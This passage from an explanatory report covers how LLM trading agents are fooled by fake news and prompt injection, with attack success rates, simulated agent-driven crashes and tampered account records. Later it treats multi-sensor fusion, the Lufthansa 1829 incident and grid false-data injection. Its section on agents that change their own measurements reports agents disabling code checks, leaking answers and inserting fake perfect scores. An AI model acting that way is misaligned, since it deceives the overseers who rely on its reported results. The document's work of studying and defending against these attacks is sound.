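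A filter can look for prompt injection because news reports rarely contain instructions to the reader. A false report has no such sign, and its text alone can't show whether the event it describes happened. If a true report and a false one have the same wording, a filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. Suppose a feed carries 1,000 genuine reports of arrests and resignations and 100 fakes written in the same style. A filter strict enough to block 90 of the fakes will also block about 900 of the genuine reports.

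The argument holds only as far as the fakes resemble real news. A filter can catch some fakes, such as those that swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. But a language model can write a fluent fake for less than a cent. To tell it from real news, an agent needs information from outside the item, such as who published it, whether unrelated outlets confirm it, or whether it fits the market data. The first true report of an event is also unconfirmed, so an agent that waits for confirmation loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

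### Ten thousand trading decisions

Wang and Saxena measured how often fake content changes a trading agent's decision. Their agent, built on OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, received a stock's recent prices, technical indicators, its own position and the news. It then chose to buy, sell or hold, and gave a number of shares. For each of 15 US stocks, they recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added one fake item and ran the agent ten more times. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which an attack changes the agent's decision. The decision never changed when they reran the agent 150 times with nothing added, so chance variation can't explain the results.

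Fake information changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of 3,750 trials, and prompt injection did so in 14 percent of 3,000. Further experiments brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. A single false fact was the most effective kind of fake information, changing the decision in 79 percent of trials, and a vague claim that sentiment had turned was the least effective, at 51 percent. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision in every trial on all 15 stocks. Adding as many as 240 other headlines to the feed gave no protection, but these were general market commentary and none contradicted the fake information.

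Both headline figures depend on the test setup. A quarter of the prompt-injection trials involved attempts to misuse tools that this agent didn't have; excluding those trials, the rate is 16 percent. The injected texts were also simple and fixed. In their September study, Wang and Saxena list published tests on other kinds of agent in which more carefully adapted prompt injections succeeded 63 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. Trading agents may well be vulnerable to those too. Success rates can also be lower. AutoRedTrader, a rival system for generating financial misinformation, had a reported success rate of only 27 percent on Bitcoin data.

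An attack can change a decision without producing the one the attacker wanted. In a separate set of 990 trials that imitated 22 kinds of event, 543 decisions changed, and 474 of those became the order the attacker intended. For an attacker who needed a particular order, the success rate was 48 percent, which is the more relevant figure for q in the cost condition.

The cost of the attack, C, is close to zero, but so is the gain from fooling one agent. A fake item drove the agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, and Wang and Saxena estimate that an order of that size costs at most $5 to $20 in price movement. To collect that, the attacker needs money in the market and has to trade at the right moment. The attack is worthwhile only if many agents read the same feed and react the same way.

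### Credibility cues, positions and larger models

The success rate of the report of the chief executive's arrest fell from 100 percent to zero when Wang and Saxena removed either its source, such as "federal investigators", or its urgent wording, such as "BREAKING". They conclude that the agent responds more to the appearance of credibility than to the claim itself.

That is a strong conclusion from a small test, which tried each version of the report five times on one stock. The test also counted "trading halt" as a source cue, although a halt in trading is a fact that makes an arrest more believable. In the September study, three newer models sold in response to a report with no source. The cues clearly mattered to one older model, but it would be unwise to count on agents to ignore unsourced rumours.

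The attack's success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. An invented panel of technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions on the ten stocks the agent would otherwise have left alone, and 12 percent on the five it was about to buy. Much of this gap probably comes from how success is counted. The panels were optimistic, so they mostly matched the agent's plan to buy the five stocks, and a match doesn't count as a success. False facts worked in both situations, at 69 and 100 percent. When the agent already owned the stock, the rate fell to zero in a smaller test, but only because the agent was going to sell anyway, so neither this result nor the 12 percent shows that it resisted the attack.

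Larger models did better against some fakes. The table gives success rates for five attacks on five stocks, with three runs of each.

| Fake content | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact (two attacks) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim of changed sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average of all trials | 65% | 44% | 45% |

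GPT-4o apparently detected when fake indicators contradicted the real ones it had been given. It had no data to check a reported arrest against, so false facts still affected its decisions. GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before it answers, never acted on the arrest report for the two stocks it didn't own, but often reversed its decision on the three it did. Wang and Saxena read the two models' similar averages as evidence that reasoning is no defence. The averages hide an improvement: GPT-5 more than halved the success of the most dangerous kind of fake. However, it did much worse than GPT-4o on invented indicators, which is hard to explain. Most entries in the table rest on only 15 trials.

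These figures may be too low for a real feed. In the tests above, the fake item came last, under a label that marked it as adversarial. When Wang and Saxena instead put it first as an ordinary headline, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from zero to 46 percent. Rates across the four models they tested, which did not include GPT-5, ranged from 46 to 72 percent.

Most of the 10,000 decisions came from GPT-4o-mini, which Wang and Saxena chose because a trader who acts on news wants a fast and cheap model. That is reasonable for some users, but TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design for such agents, already ran on GPT-6 Sol by default. The test agent also couldn't search for a second report, as many deployed agents can. Splitting the work among several agents helped when one reviewed the others' findings, but not when they debated as equals. All the trials used English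 text and US stocks. The fake items weren't tuned to the agent, so a determined attacker might do better.

### What the published designs leave out

A fooled agent does less damage if something outside the model limits it. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 published designs for trading agents. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond, and none checked both where a news item came from and whether a second source confirmed it. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to reach a decision, so a halt that depends on the model would come long after a sudden fall.

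Seven of the designs had published code, but none of it enforced a loss limit or a position cap outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk-control agent and a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price drops to a set level, but the released code contains neither. All seven are research prototypes that can't place orders with a broker by themselves, so a company that deployed one could add its own limits. The published code doesn't show whether companies do so.

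The September study also tested three newer models, all fast and inexpensive: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and was given an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time, nearly always the whole position. In the October study, a similar rumour changed only 29 percent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but most of those agents had no shares to sell.

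Wang and Saxena then replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold everything on the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. But when given the White House tweet and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and nearly always replied that the news needed confirmation, so even a cheap model can treat a report as unproven.

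Gemini's caution was less reassuring because it apparently depended on recall of the 2013 hoax, which would not help against a new one. Gemini sold in 28 percent of decisions when the White House tweet named Barack Obama, and in 96 percent when the tweet said "the President" instead. When it didn't sell on the original wording, its reply usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax.

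### How 400 agents crash a simulated price

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock to see what happens when many such agents trade it. The stock is worth $100 throughout. Whenever its price is below $100, other traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar of the gap. Each agent holds 300 shares, decides once every four minutes, and buys or sells as often as the tested models did.

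Selling shares faster pushes the price down further. If someone sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, they sell 200 shares per second, which the other traders will absorb once the price is $2.50 below value. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6 percent. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but they sell within about four minutes of a fake headline. The simulated headline reached 14 in 15 of them, so they sold about 467 shares per second, which the other traders would absorb only at $5.83 below value.

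The actual fall averaged 9.6 percent, probably because each agent sells all its shares in one order and the orders sometimes bunch together. Other runs support this explanation. With 200 agents, selling at the steady rate would lower the price by only about 3 percent, yet the price fell at least 5 percent in around nine runs out of ten. It never fell that far when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 300 agents or more, the price fell at least 5 percent in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used.

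US exchanges use a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down to pause trading in large stocks when prices jump suddenly. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price stays at $100 for one minute and then slides steadily to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the 8 percent fall narrowly avoids the pause.

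Wang and Saxena then added the three controls that the published designs lacked. The automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the model. The hard limits cap each position and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents after a fake headline, after the ten-minute sale described above, and after a much larger sale that imitates the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within an hour.

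| | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt is the best single control because it responds to a fall in price, whatever the cause. But the agents' ordinary trading sometimes triggers it too. In a calm hour, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. The hard limits respond more slowly after a headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost money.

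The second-source rule looks perfect against fake headlines partly because the simulation assumes that no second source repeats the fake. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the price still crashed in 88 percent of runs. Real news outlets often copy one another, and the 2000 hoax arrived through a press-release service and the 2013 hoax through a real news agency's account.

How an agent limits its losses also matters. A hard limit that froze trading after a 3 percent loss worked well, but a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same point made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, and they sold too.

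The simulation is better evidence for this mechanism than for how likely a real crash is. Real agents don't all decide at the same moment, and when each simulated agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the price in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 still did so in 97 percent. Wang and Saxena also found that 1,500 agents always crashed a market five times as deep, and they note that this is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of stock, whereas Robinhood's accounts hold roughly $1,700 on average. To sell as much stock as the 1,500 simulated agents hold, $45 million, Robinhood's agentic accounts would need to have about 18 percent of all their money in that one stock. By default, customers must also approve each trade. A crash of this kind in a large company's shares therefore looks unlikely at present,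 though crashing a thinly traded stock would take far less money.

### When agents' trades become the next reading

In the ten-minute sale, 400 DeepSeek agents turn a 2.6 percent fall in price into a 6.7 percent fall, with no attacker or false news involved. Some agents sell when the price drops and they are losing money, which lowers the price that the next agents read. The price, their proxy, is then no longer an independent measurement, because it partly reflects what other agents did a minute earlier. An agent that treats the drop as news about the company is partly reacting to sales by agents like itself.

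The strength of the loop depends on the model and on how often it makes decisions. Luna never traded on price alone, so agents that followed it added nothing to the fall. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the 2010-style crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent. Deciding faster might help a single agent, but when many agents do it, other buyers have less time to step in.

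If the agents made unrelated mistakes, these would mostly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the condition for this. Take the part of each agent's trade that doesn't correct a wrong price, and let σ² be its variance and ρ the average correlation between agents. For N agents, the variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Averaging the outputs of more models lowers the variance, but only to a floor. Across seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the measured variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010. Averaging many of these models therefore reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

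They also found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that having the same developer made no significant difference. These findings rest on 21 pairs drawn from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. If the findings hold, buying agents from several companies gives less protection than one would expect.

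Acting alike isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When the agents had a sound estimate of that value, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only these agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the false evidence from that of the instructions.

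Agents can behave alike without communicating. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), trading signals requested separately from different models still agreed. The paper also cites research on real markets, which found that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's release. That is consistent with investors relying on the same models, although much else changed in those years.

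### A false record of the agent's own account

A trading agent reads its own account as well as market data. Normally this limits its trading, because it stops buying a stock once it sees that it owns some. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disrupted this process by altering the number of shares that agents saw in their accounts. The agents started with $5,000 and traded on replayed US stock prices for October. Prices, instructions and the true trading record stayed the same.

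One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, always saw tampered data showing that it owned none of a certain stock. It kept buying, and at one point had 63 percent of its money in a single stock. A second agent, which followed fixed stages, always saw tampered data showing that it owned some. It kept selling shares it no longer had, which the simulation treated as short selling, a bet that the price will fall. The price rose, and the agent lost 61 percent of its money. It gained 0.9 percent without tampering.

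The first agent earned 9.8 percent with the false record and 7.8 percent without it, because the stock it kept buying went up. In Wang and Saxena's October study, a two-month campaign of optimistic fakes also left the victims better off, by $1,309 on average, in a rising market. Profit is therefore a poor test of whether someone has manipulated an agent.

Yan and colleagues' attacker needs access to the operator's systems, which is much harder to get than a social media account. They also tested only one month, without trading fees, so their results are weak evidence about the size of losses in other periods. But the record can go wrong without such access. In another of their tests, false prices led an agent to buy Apple shares one day and sell them all the next. On the third day, the agent treated nine of them as still in its account and did nothing, although nobody had tampered with its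 account record.

### Agents that change their own measurements

False readings can come from other people or from mistakes, but an agent that can write to its own records could also produce one itself. *Measurement tampering* means that an agent changes a measurement it acts on or is judged by, so that the measurement shows success even though the outcome it stands for hasn't happened. For instance, a trading agent judged by its account value might edit its trade log, or buy a thinly traded token to raise the price at which its own holdings are valued, much as Eisenberg did with MNGO.

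*AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes tampering from reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits an existing flaw in the scoring method. In the soil carbon market, a landowner who enrols the driest plots is exploiting a flaw, while one who rewrites the instrument's software is tampering. A better scoring method may be enough to stop the first landowner, but the second can corrupt that method too.

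Most of the evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to see whether agents would tamper. In these tests, agents have switched off checks on their code, leaked the correct answers and falsified intermediate results. Agents can therefore tamper when a task gives them the chance, but how often they do so depends heavily on how the task is set up.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering that nobody had planted. They studied research systems that repeatedly rewrite the software around a language model, including the code that runs tests, records scores and chooses which version to keep. In their example, two lines in a long, otherwise harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves the result, so the next round builds on a version that only appears to be better.

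Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audit the published runs of five such systems. The share of rounds in which it reported at least one problem ranged from 18 to 85 percent across the systems. The definition of a problem included incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, and it didn't require intent to cheat, so 85 percent isn't the share of rounds with faked scores. When the researchers tested the auditor on edits they had planted, it found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless edits. The ranking of the five systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

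These were real runs of research prototypes, and there is much less evidence from everyday use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (August 2025) reported that its authors knew of no significant harm from a test that failed because an AI deceived it on its own initiative. In the diesel emissions scandal, the best-known case of software cheating a test, people had written the software to detect the test and lower the car's emissions during it. More capable agents have come into use since August 2025, so the absence of known harm then offers little reassurance now.

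A trading firm can prevent the simplest kind of tampering by taking balances and past orders from the broker's records, which the agent can't edit. Some published designs leave the agent's own record open to tampering. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents logs past decisions in a format that the model's text can imitate, so a planted news item could lead the model to write a false decision into its history. The broker's records would reveal a forged trade, but not an agent that raised the value of its holdings through real purchases, because the broker would record those purchases correctly.

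## Combining several sources

A trading firm that compares its agent's log with the broker's records has two sources for the same fact. If they disagree, the firm knows one is wrong, but it needs some other reason to believe the broker. A third source could break the tie. Price oracles, aircraft and groups of AI models use this method. It works well against a single bad source but much less well when several go wrong together.

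### Medians and majority votes

The usual way to combine numbers is to take the median, the middle value when they are put in order. Suppose five thermometers at an airport read 18.1, 18.2, 18.3, 18.4 and 18.6°C. If someone heats the second one to 40°C, the average rises from 18.3 to 22.7°C, but the median rises only from 18.3 to 18.4°C.

With 2f + 1 sources, the median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as no more than f sources are corrupt. At least f + 1 readings are at or above the median, and at least f + 1 are at or below it. Only f readings can be false, so each group includes at least one honest reading. Three sources therefore tolerate one corrupt source, and five tolerate two. If f + 1 sources are corrupt, the attacker can put the median anywhere. Two sources tolerate none, because the median of two numbers is their average. An attacker who controls one of the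 two quotes in a blended price, like Nostra's, can therefore make that price as wrong as they want.

An attacker can still move the median within the honest range, so the guarantee is weakest close to a threshold. For example, heating both the thermometers reading 18.2 and 18.4°C raises the median to 18.6°C. If a bet settles on the nearest whole degree, the result changes from 18 to 19, and a trader who bet against 18, as one did in Paris, wins.

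A majority vote does the same job for yes-or-no reports and tolerates the same number of wrong ones. With both methods, that number depends on how many sources report. An attacker who controls two of five sources and knocks two honest ones offline has a majority of the remaining three. The sources must also be independent. Orisi, an early oracle for Bitcoin, collected votes from several reporters, but Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that the reporters could collude, and that one anonymous person could pose as many of them.

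### Any, most or all

A majority is only one possible rule. A system could also act when any source reports the event, or only when all of them do. Suppose each of three sensors raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has happened, and misses 10 percent of real events. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two raise a false alarm together is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

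Now suppose that a fifth of each sensor's false alarms come from something that sets off all three, such as a power surge. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate sources wrong together. The surge produces a false majority 1 percent of the time. Each sensor also has about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm of its own, and these coincide often enough to add almost half a percentage point. The total is about 1.5 percent, twice the earlier figure, even though each sensor is as reliable as before.

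| Rule for acting | False triggers, independent errors | False triggers, a fifth with a common cause | Misses, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 14.3% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 1.0% | 27.1% |

The "any" rule almost never misses an event but often triggers falsely, and the "all" rule does the opposite. Common causes of error affect the "all" rule most, raising its false-trigger rate about 80-fold. Adding sensors doesn't fix this. With five sensors and a majority rule, the false-trigger rate would be about 0.1 percent if the errors were independent, but the surge, a common cause, keeps it above 1 percent.

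The choice of rule also determines how many of three sensors an attacker has to corrupt. Someone who wants to cause the action must corrupt one sensor under "any", two under "most" and three under "all". Someone who wants to prevent it must corrupt three, two and one, respectively. The "all" rule would have made it harder for the farmers who blocked rain gauges to collect drought payments fraudulently, but it would let anyone who opposed a payment stop it by tampering with a single gauge.

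### How many sources are really there?

As with the trading agents whose errors were correlated, averaging more sources helps only up to a point. Statisticians express this as the *effective number* of sources, the number of independent ones whose average would be equally precise. To find it, they divide the variance of a single source's error by the variance of the average. For n sources with an average correlation r between each pair of errors, the result is

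n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0, the effective number of sources is n, and when r is 1, it is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so sources with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than two independent ones.

In the power-surge example, the correlation between two sensors' false alarms is about 0.19, which makes three sensors worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority's false-trigger rate doubled despite this seemingly small loss. The formula describes the typical error of an average. It can understate the harm when the system votes and failures are rare, because nearly all the wrong decisions may then come from the common cause. The correlation is also hard to estimate for rare failures, since an operator might watch the three sensors for months before the first surge.

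### Two frozen sensors and a correct third

Lufthansa Flight 1829 shows how comparing sensors can lead a system to reject the correct one. The flight left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A321, had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle reaches a limit, which falls as the aircraft flies faster.

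According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigator, sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb at about 4.2° and 4.6°. Nothing happened at first, but as the aircraft gained speed, the limit dropped to 4.2°, below the 4.5° the computers had calculated. When the crew switched off the autopilot at 8:03, the computers lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it by pulling the control all the way back.

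The computers compared each sensor's reading with the mean of all three and rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from it. Suppose two sensors are frozen at 4.5° and the third correctly reads 1.5°. The mean is 3.5°, so the frozen sensors are 1° away and the correct one is 2° away. When two of three sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean, whether it is right or wrong. Using the median would have failed too, because the median would have been a frozen reading.

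Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* correctly explains that the computers disregarded the third sensor because they treated two similar values as correct. But this rejection didn't start the descent. The computers used only sensors 1 and 2 to calculate the angle as long as those two passed the comparison, and they rejected the third about a minute after the crew switched off the autopilot. The third sensor was meant to expose a fault in the other two, but it looked faulty itself because the comparison favored the two that agreed.

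The rejection also misled people. The aircraft displayed a fault message for sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, saw no change and switched it back on. The technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen only at 8:52, after looking at the readings themselves. The crew switched off unit 2, which put the aircraft into a mode without this protection, and landed safely.

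The common cause was probably ice. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jam to water that froze under part of the sensors' moving vanes. All three sensors were the same model and had the same weakness, although one did not jam. Water had also frozen inside two angle-of-attack sensors before a 2008 crash near Perpignan that killed seven people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that water got in when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier.

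Airbus later changed the software. After several reports of multiple blocked sensors, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required US operators to install a version that was better at detecting such blockages. Such software can check for readings that don't change. A vane that stays at exactly 4.2° while the aircraft turns and accelerates is suspicious even if another vane gives the same reading.

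### Ten copies of one model

AI models can share errors without sharing any hardware. Wang and Saxena's September study of trading agents cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The figure comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. For each pair of copies, the study measured the correlation between their errors on 50 questions. The average correlation was 0.70, which makes the ten copies equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

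The copies were not really forecasting, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and the answers were already known. Copies of one model have learned the same misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower for real forecasts, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge. The copies could also see the market price before they bet, which may account for some of the similarity. When copies of Llama answered separately, the correlation was 0.59, which would make ten copies equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

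The general result still looks sound. Going from five copies to 40 left the effective number of independent agents between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was right 66 to 70 percent of the time, no better than a single copy. Different models were more independent. Across four model families, the average correlation between models was 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

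Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give answers that people or an automated judge prefer. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage. In the larger model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75. But accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent, so a buyer can't choose between the versions using the effective number alone.

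Choosing sources only for their independence can favour bad ones. Begin and colleagues made one model's answers more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At the highest setting they tried, ten copies were equivalent to 3.4 independent ones instead of about 1.5, but accuracy fell from about 70 to 62 percent. The copies were more independent because more of their mistakes were random. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked better. This raised the equivalent number of independent copies from about 1.6 to 2.1 with no apparent loss of accuracy.

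### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota tested the method on an oracle's task, deciding whether something has already happened. For each of 1,189 questions from Kalshi's prediction markets, he gave three models from different developers the same package of up to ten web sources. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in his text and GPT-4o in his tables. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence.

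| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91 percent of the time. The best method was right 83.43 percent of the time, with 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone. That gain is small enough that it may be luck, particularly since the 1,189 questions come from only 703 separate markets. It wasn't larger because the models' errors were correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.529 to 0.689 for the three pairs of models, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

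Voting can also reduce accuracy when one source is much better than the others. On 80 questions about elections, the best single model was right 95 percent of the time and the weighted vote 91 percent, because two wrong models sometimes outvoted a correct one. On politics, the largest category, though, the weighted vote beat the best single model by about three points.

The majority vote gave 203 wrong answers, and in 114 of those all three models agreed. Sending only the disagreements to a person would miss those 114 errors. Some of them came from flaws in the evidence. One question asked whether Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered no. More models would have made the same mistake, but a second search might have fixed it.

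In other cases, all three models misread the available evidence in the same way. One question was whether a US budget bill would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. The models worked this out but still answered no, because no source explicitly stated that the bill had become law. That caution would be reasonable in one model, but a vote adds no information when all three share it.

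### Why debate doesn't help

Kota also tested a debate among the models. Each model gave an answer, received the other two models' reasoning, and could then change its answer before the vote. Accuracy dropped to 76 percent, below that of any model alone. Kota attributes the drop to correct models switching to wrong answers that other models had argued for confidently.

His figures don't support much of this explanation. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't account for a drop of about 80 correct results. The final answers and these changes imply that each model was right only about 75 or 76 percent of the time in the first round, before it had read any other model's arguments. Something else in the set-up must have lowered accuracy, perhaps the different instructions Kota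 wrote for the debate. The test is therefore only weak evidence that debate did harm, though it is good evidence that debate failed to help.

Wang and Saxena also found no benefit in their October study, which gave the same false news to a single trading agent and to three kinds of team. Each arrangement went through 200 trials, with five types of attack on each of eight stocks and five runs of each combination.

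| Arrangement | Attacks that changed the decision | Success of a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 100% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 12% |
| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then trader | 9% | 12% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% | 100% |

These rates compare each team's decision with what the single agent would have done without the fake. If each team is compared with its own normal decision instead, the aggregator's rate is still about 10 percent, but the debate's rises to 84 percent.

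The two studies agree on debate because in both of them the debaters had the same evidence and could not gather more. Debate can correct faulty reasoning if the other debaters can check each step. Kota cites earlier research in which debate raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70 to 95 percent. But nobody can check by reasoning whether police arrested a chief executive last night. If the report of the arrest is false, the debaters can only exchange opinions about it, and the trader then sees three analysts who agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites similar findings from studies of human crowds, where seeing other people's predictions made opinions less diverse and the group less accurate.

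The aggregator's success is harder to interpret. Wang and Saxena attribute it to the aggregator comparing the fake story with the other analysts' findings and the real price indicators, then passing the trader a cautious summary. The fake story still appeared in an analyst's or reviewer's output in every run, so the analysts hadn't filtered it out. But the single-analyst arrangement also cut the attack's success rate by almost two thirds, and on false facts it did exactly as well as the aggregator. A cautious summary may therefore matter more than having several analysts.

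It's also unclear whether these teams discount false news in particular or just react less to all news. Wang and Saxena estimate that the aggregator blocks almost no genuine trades, but they measured this on ordinary days, when the agents planned a trade in only one stock out of eight, and they didn't test a true report of an arrest. If the team reacted to a true report as it did to the false one, it would ignore about 88 percent of real arrests, a poor result for someone who bought the agent to trade on news.

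All three analysts read the same feed, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they read separate feeds. An attacker can easily fake several sources within one feed. In the main experiment with a single agent, posts that cited several invented sources changed 62 percent of decisions. In a smaller test, adding a false statement that analysts unanimously recommended selling raised the attack's success rate against one agent from 83 to 100 percent.

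### False data that pass a consistency check

Electricity grid operators can compare sources more rigorously because physical laws connect the readings. Suppose one meter reads 40 megawatts on one line, another reads 60 on a second line, and a third measures the two lines' total as 100. If an attacker changes the first reading to 50, the total no longer fits and the operator knows something is wrong. But if the attacker also changes the total to 110, the readings fit again and this check misses the change.

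Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that this works in general. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, they describe attacks on the calculation that estimates the state of a grid from its meters. In the standard simplified model, the readings z depend on the unknown state x through a known matrix H, plus random error e:

z = Hx + e.

There are more meters than unknowns, so the operator looks for the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. If W gives more weight to the more accurate meters, that estimate is

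x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The operator then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values implied by the estimate. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) explains that the data pass if the size of the residual is below a threshold.

*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives a short derivation of the attack. The attacker chooses any false change c to the state and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

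(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged. Lowering the alarm threshold therefore gives no protection and only produces more alarms about ordinary measurement errors. In the example with three meters, c adds 10 megawatts to the first line and nothing to the second, so the attacker adds 10, 0 and 10 to the readings.

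The attacker has to know how the grid is connected and be able to change the readings of all the meters that the false state would affect. The operator can defend against this by securing enough meters to work out the whole state from those alone, because any false state would then have to change at least one secured reading. In the example, securing the meters on both lines is enough, because the attacker could then change only the total, which would no longer match the lines. Choosing which meters to secure can matter more than adding new ones.

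The problem remains in real alternating-current grids, which don't follow the simple linear model exactly. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that false readings can also pass the check in the fuller model if they obey the same physical relations as real ones. The motive can be financial. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* describes a trader who bets on the difference between day-ahead and real-time electricity prices and corrupts meter data to move the real-time price.

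### More copies or different evidence

Combining accurate, independent sources can't fix a proxy that doesn't match its target. When Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica, the air pressure was too high for the bond to pay, and three accurate barometers would all have shown that. Extra measurements of the same proxy protect against faulty instruments and some tampering, but reducing basis risk requires a different kind of evidence.

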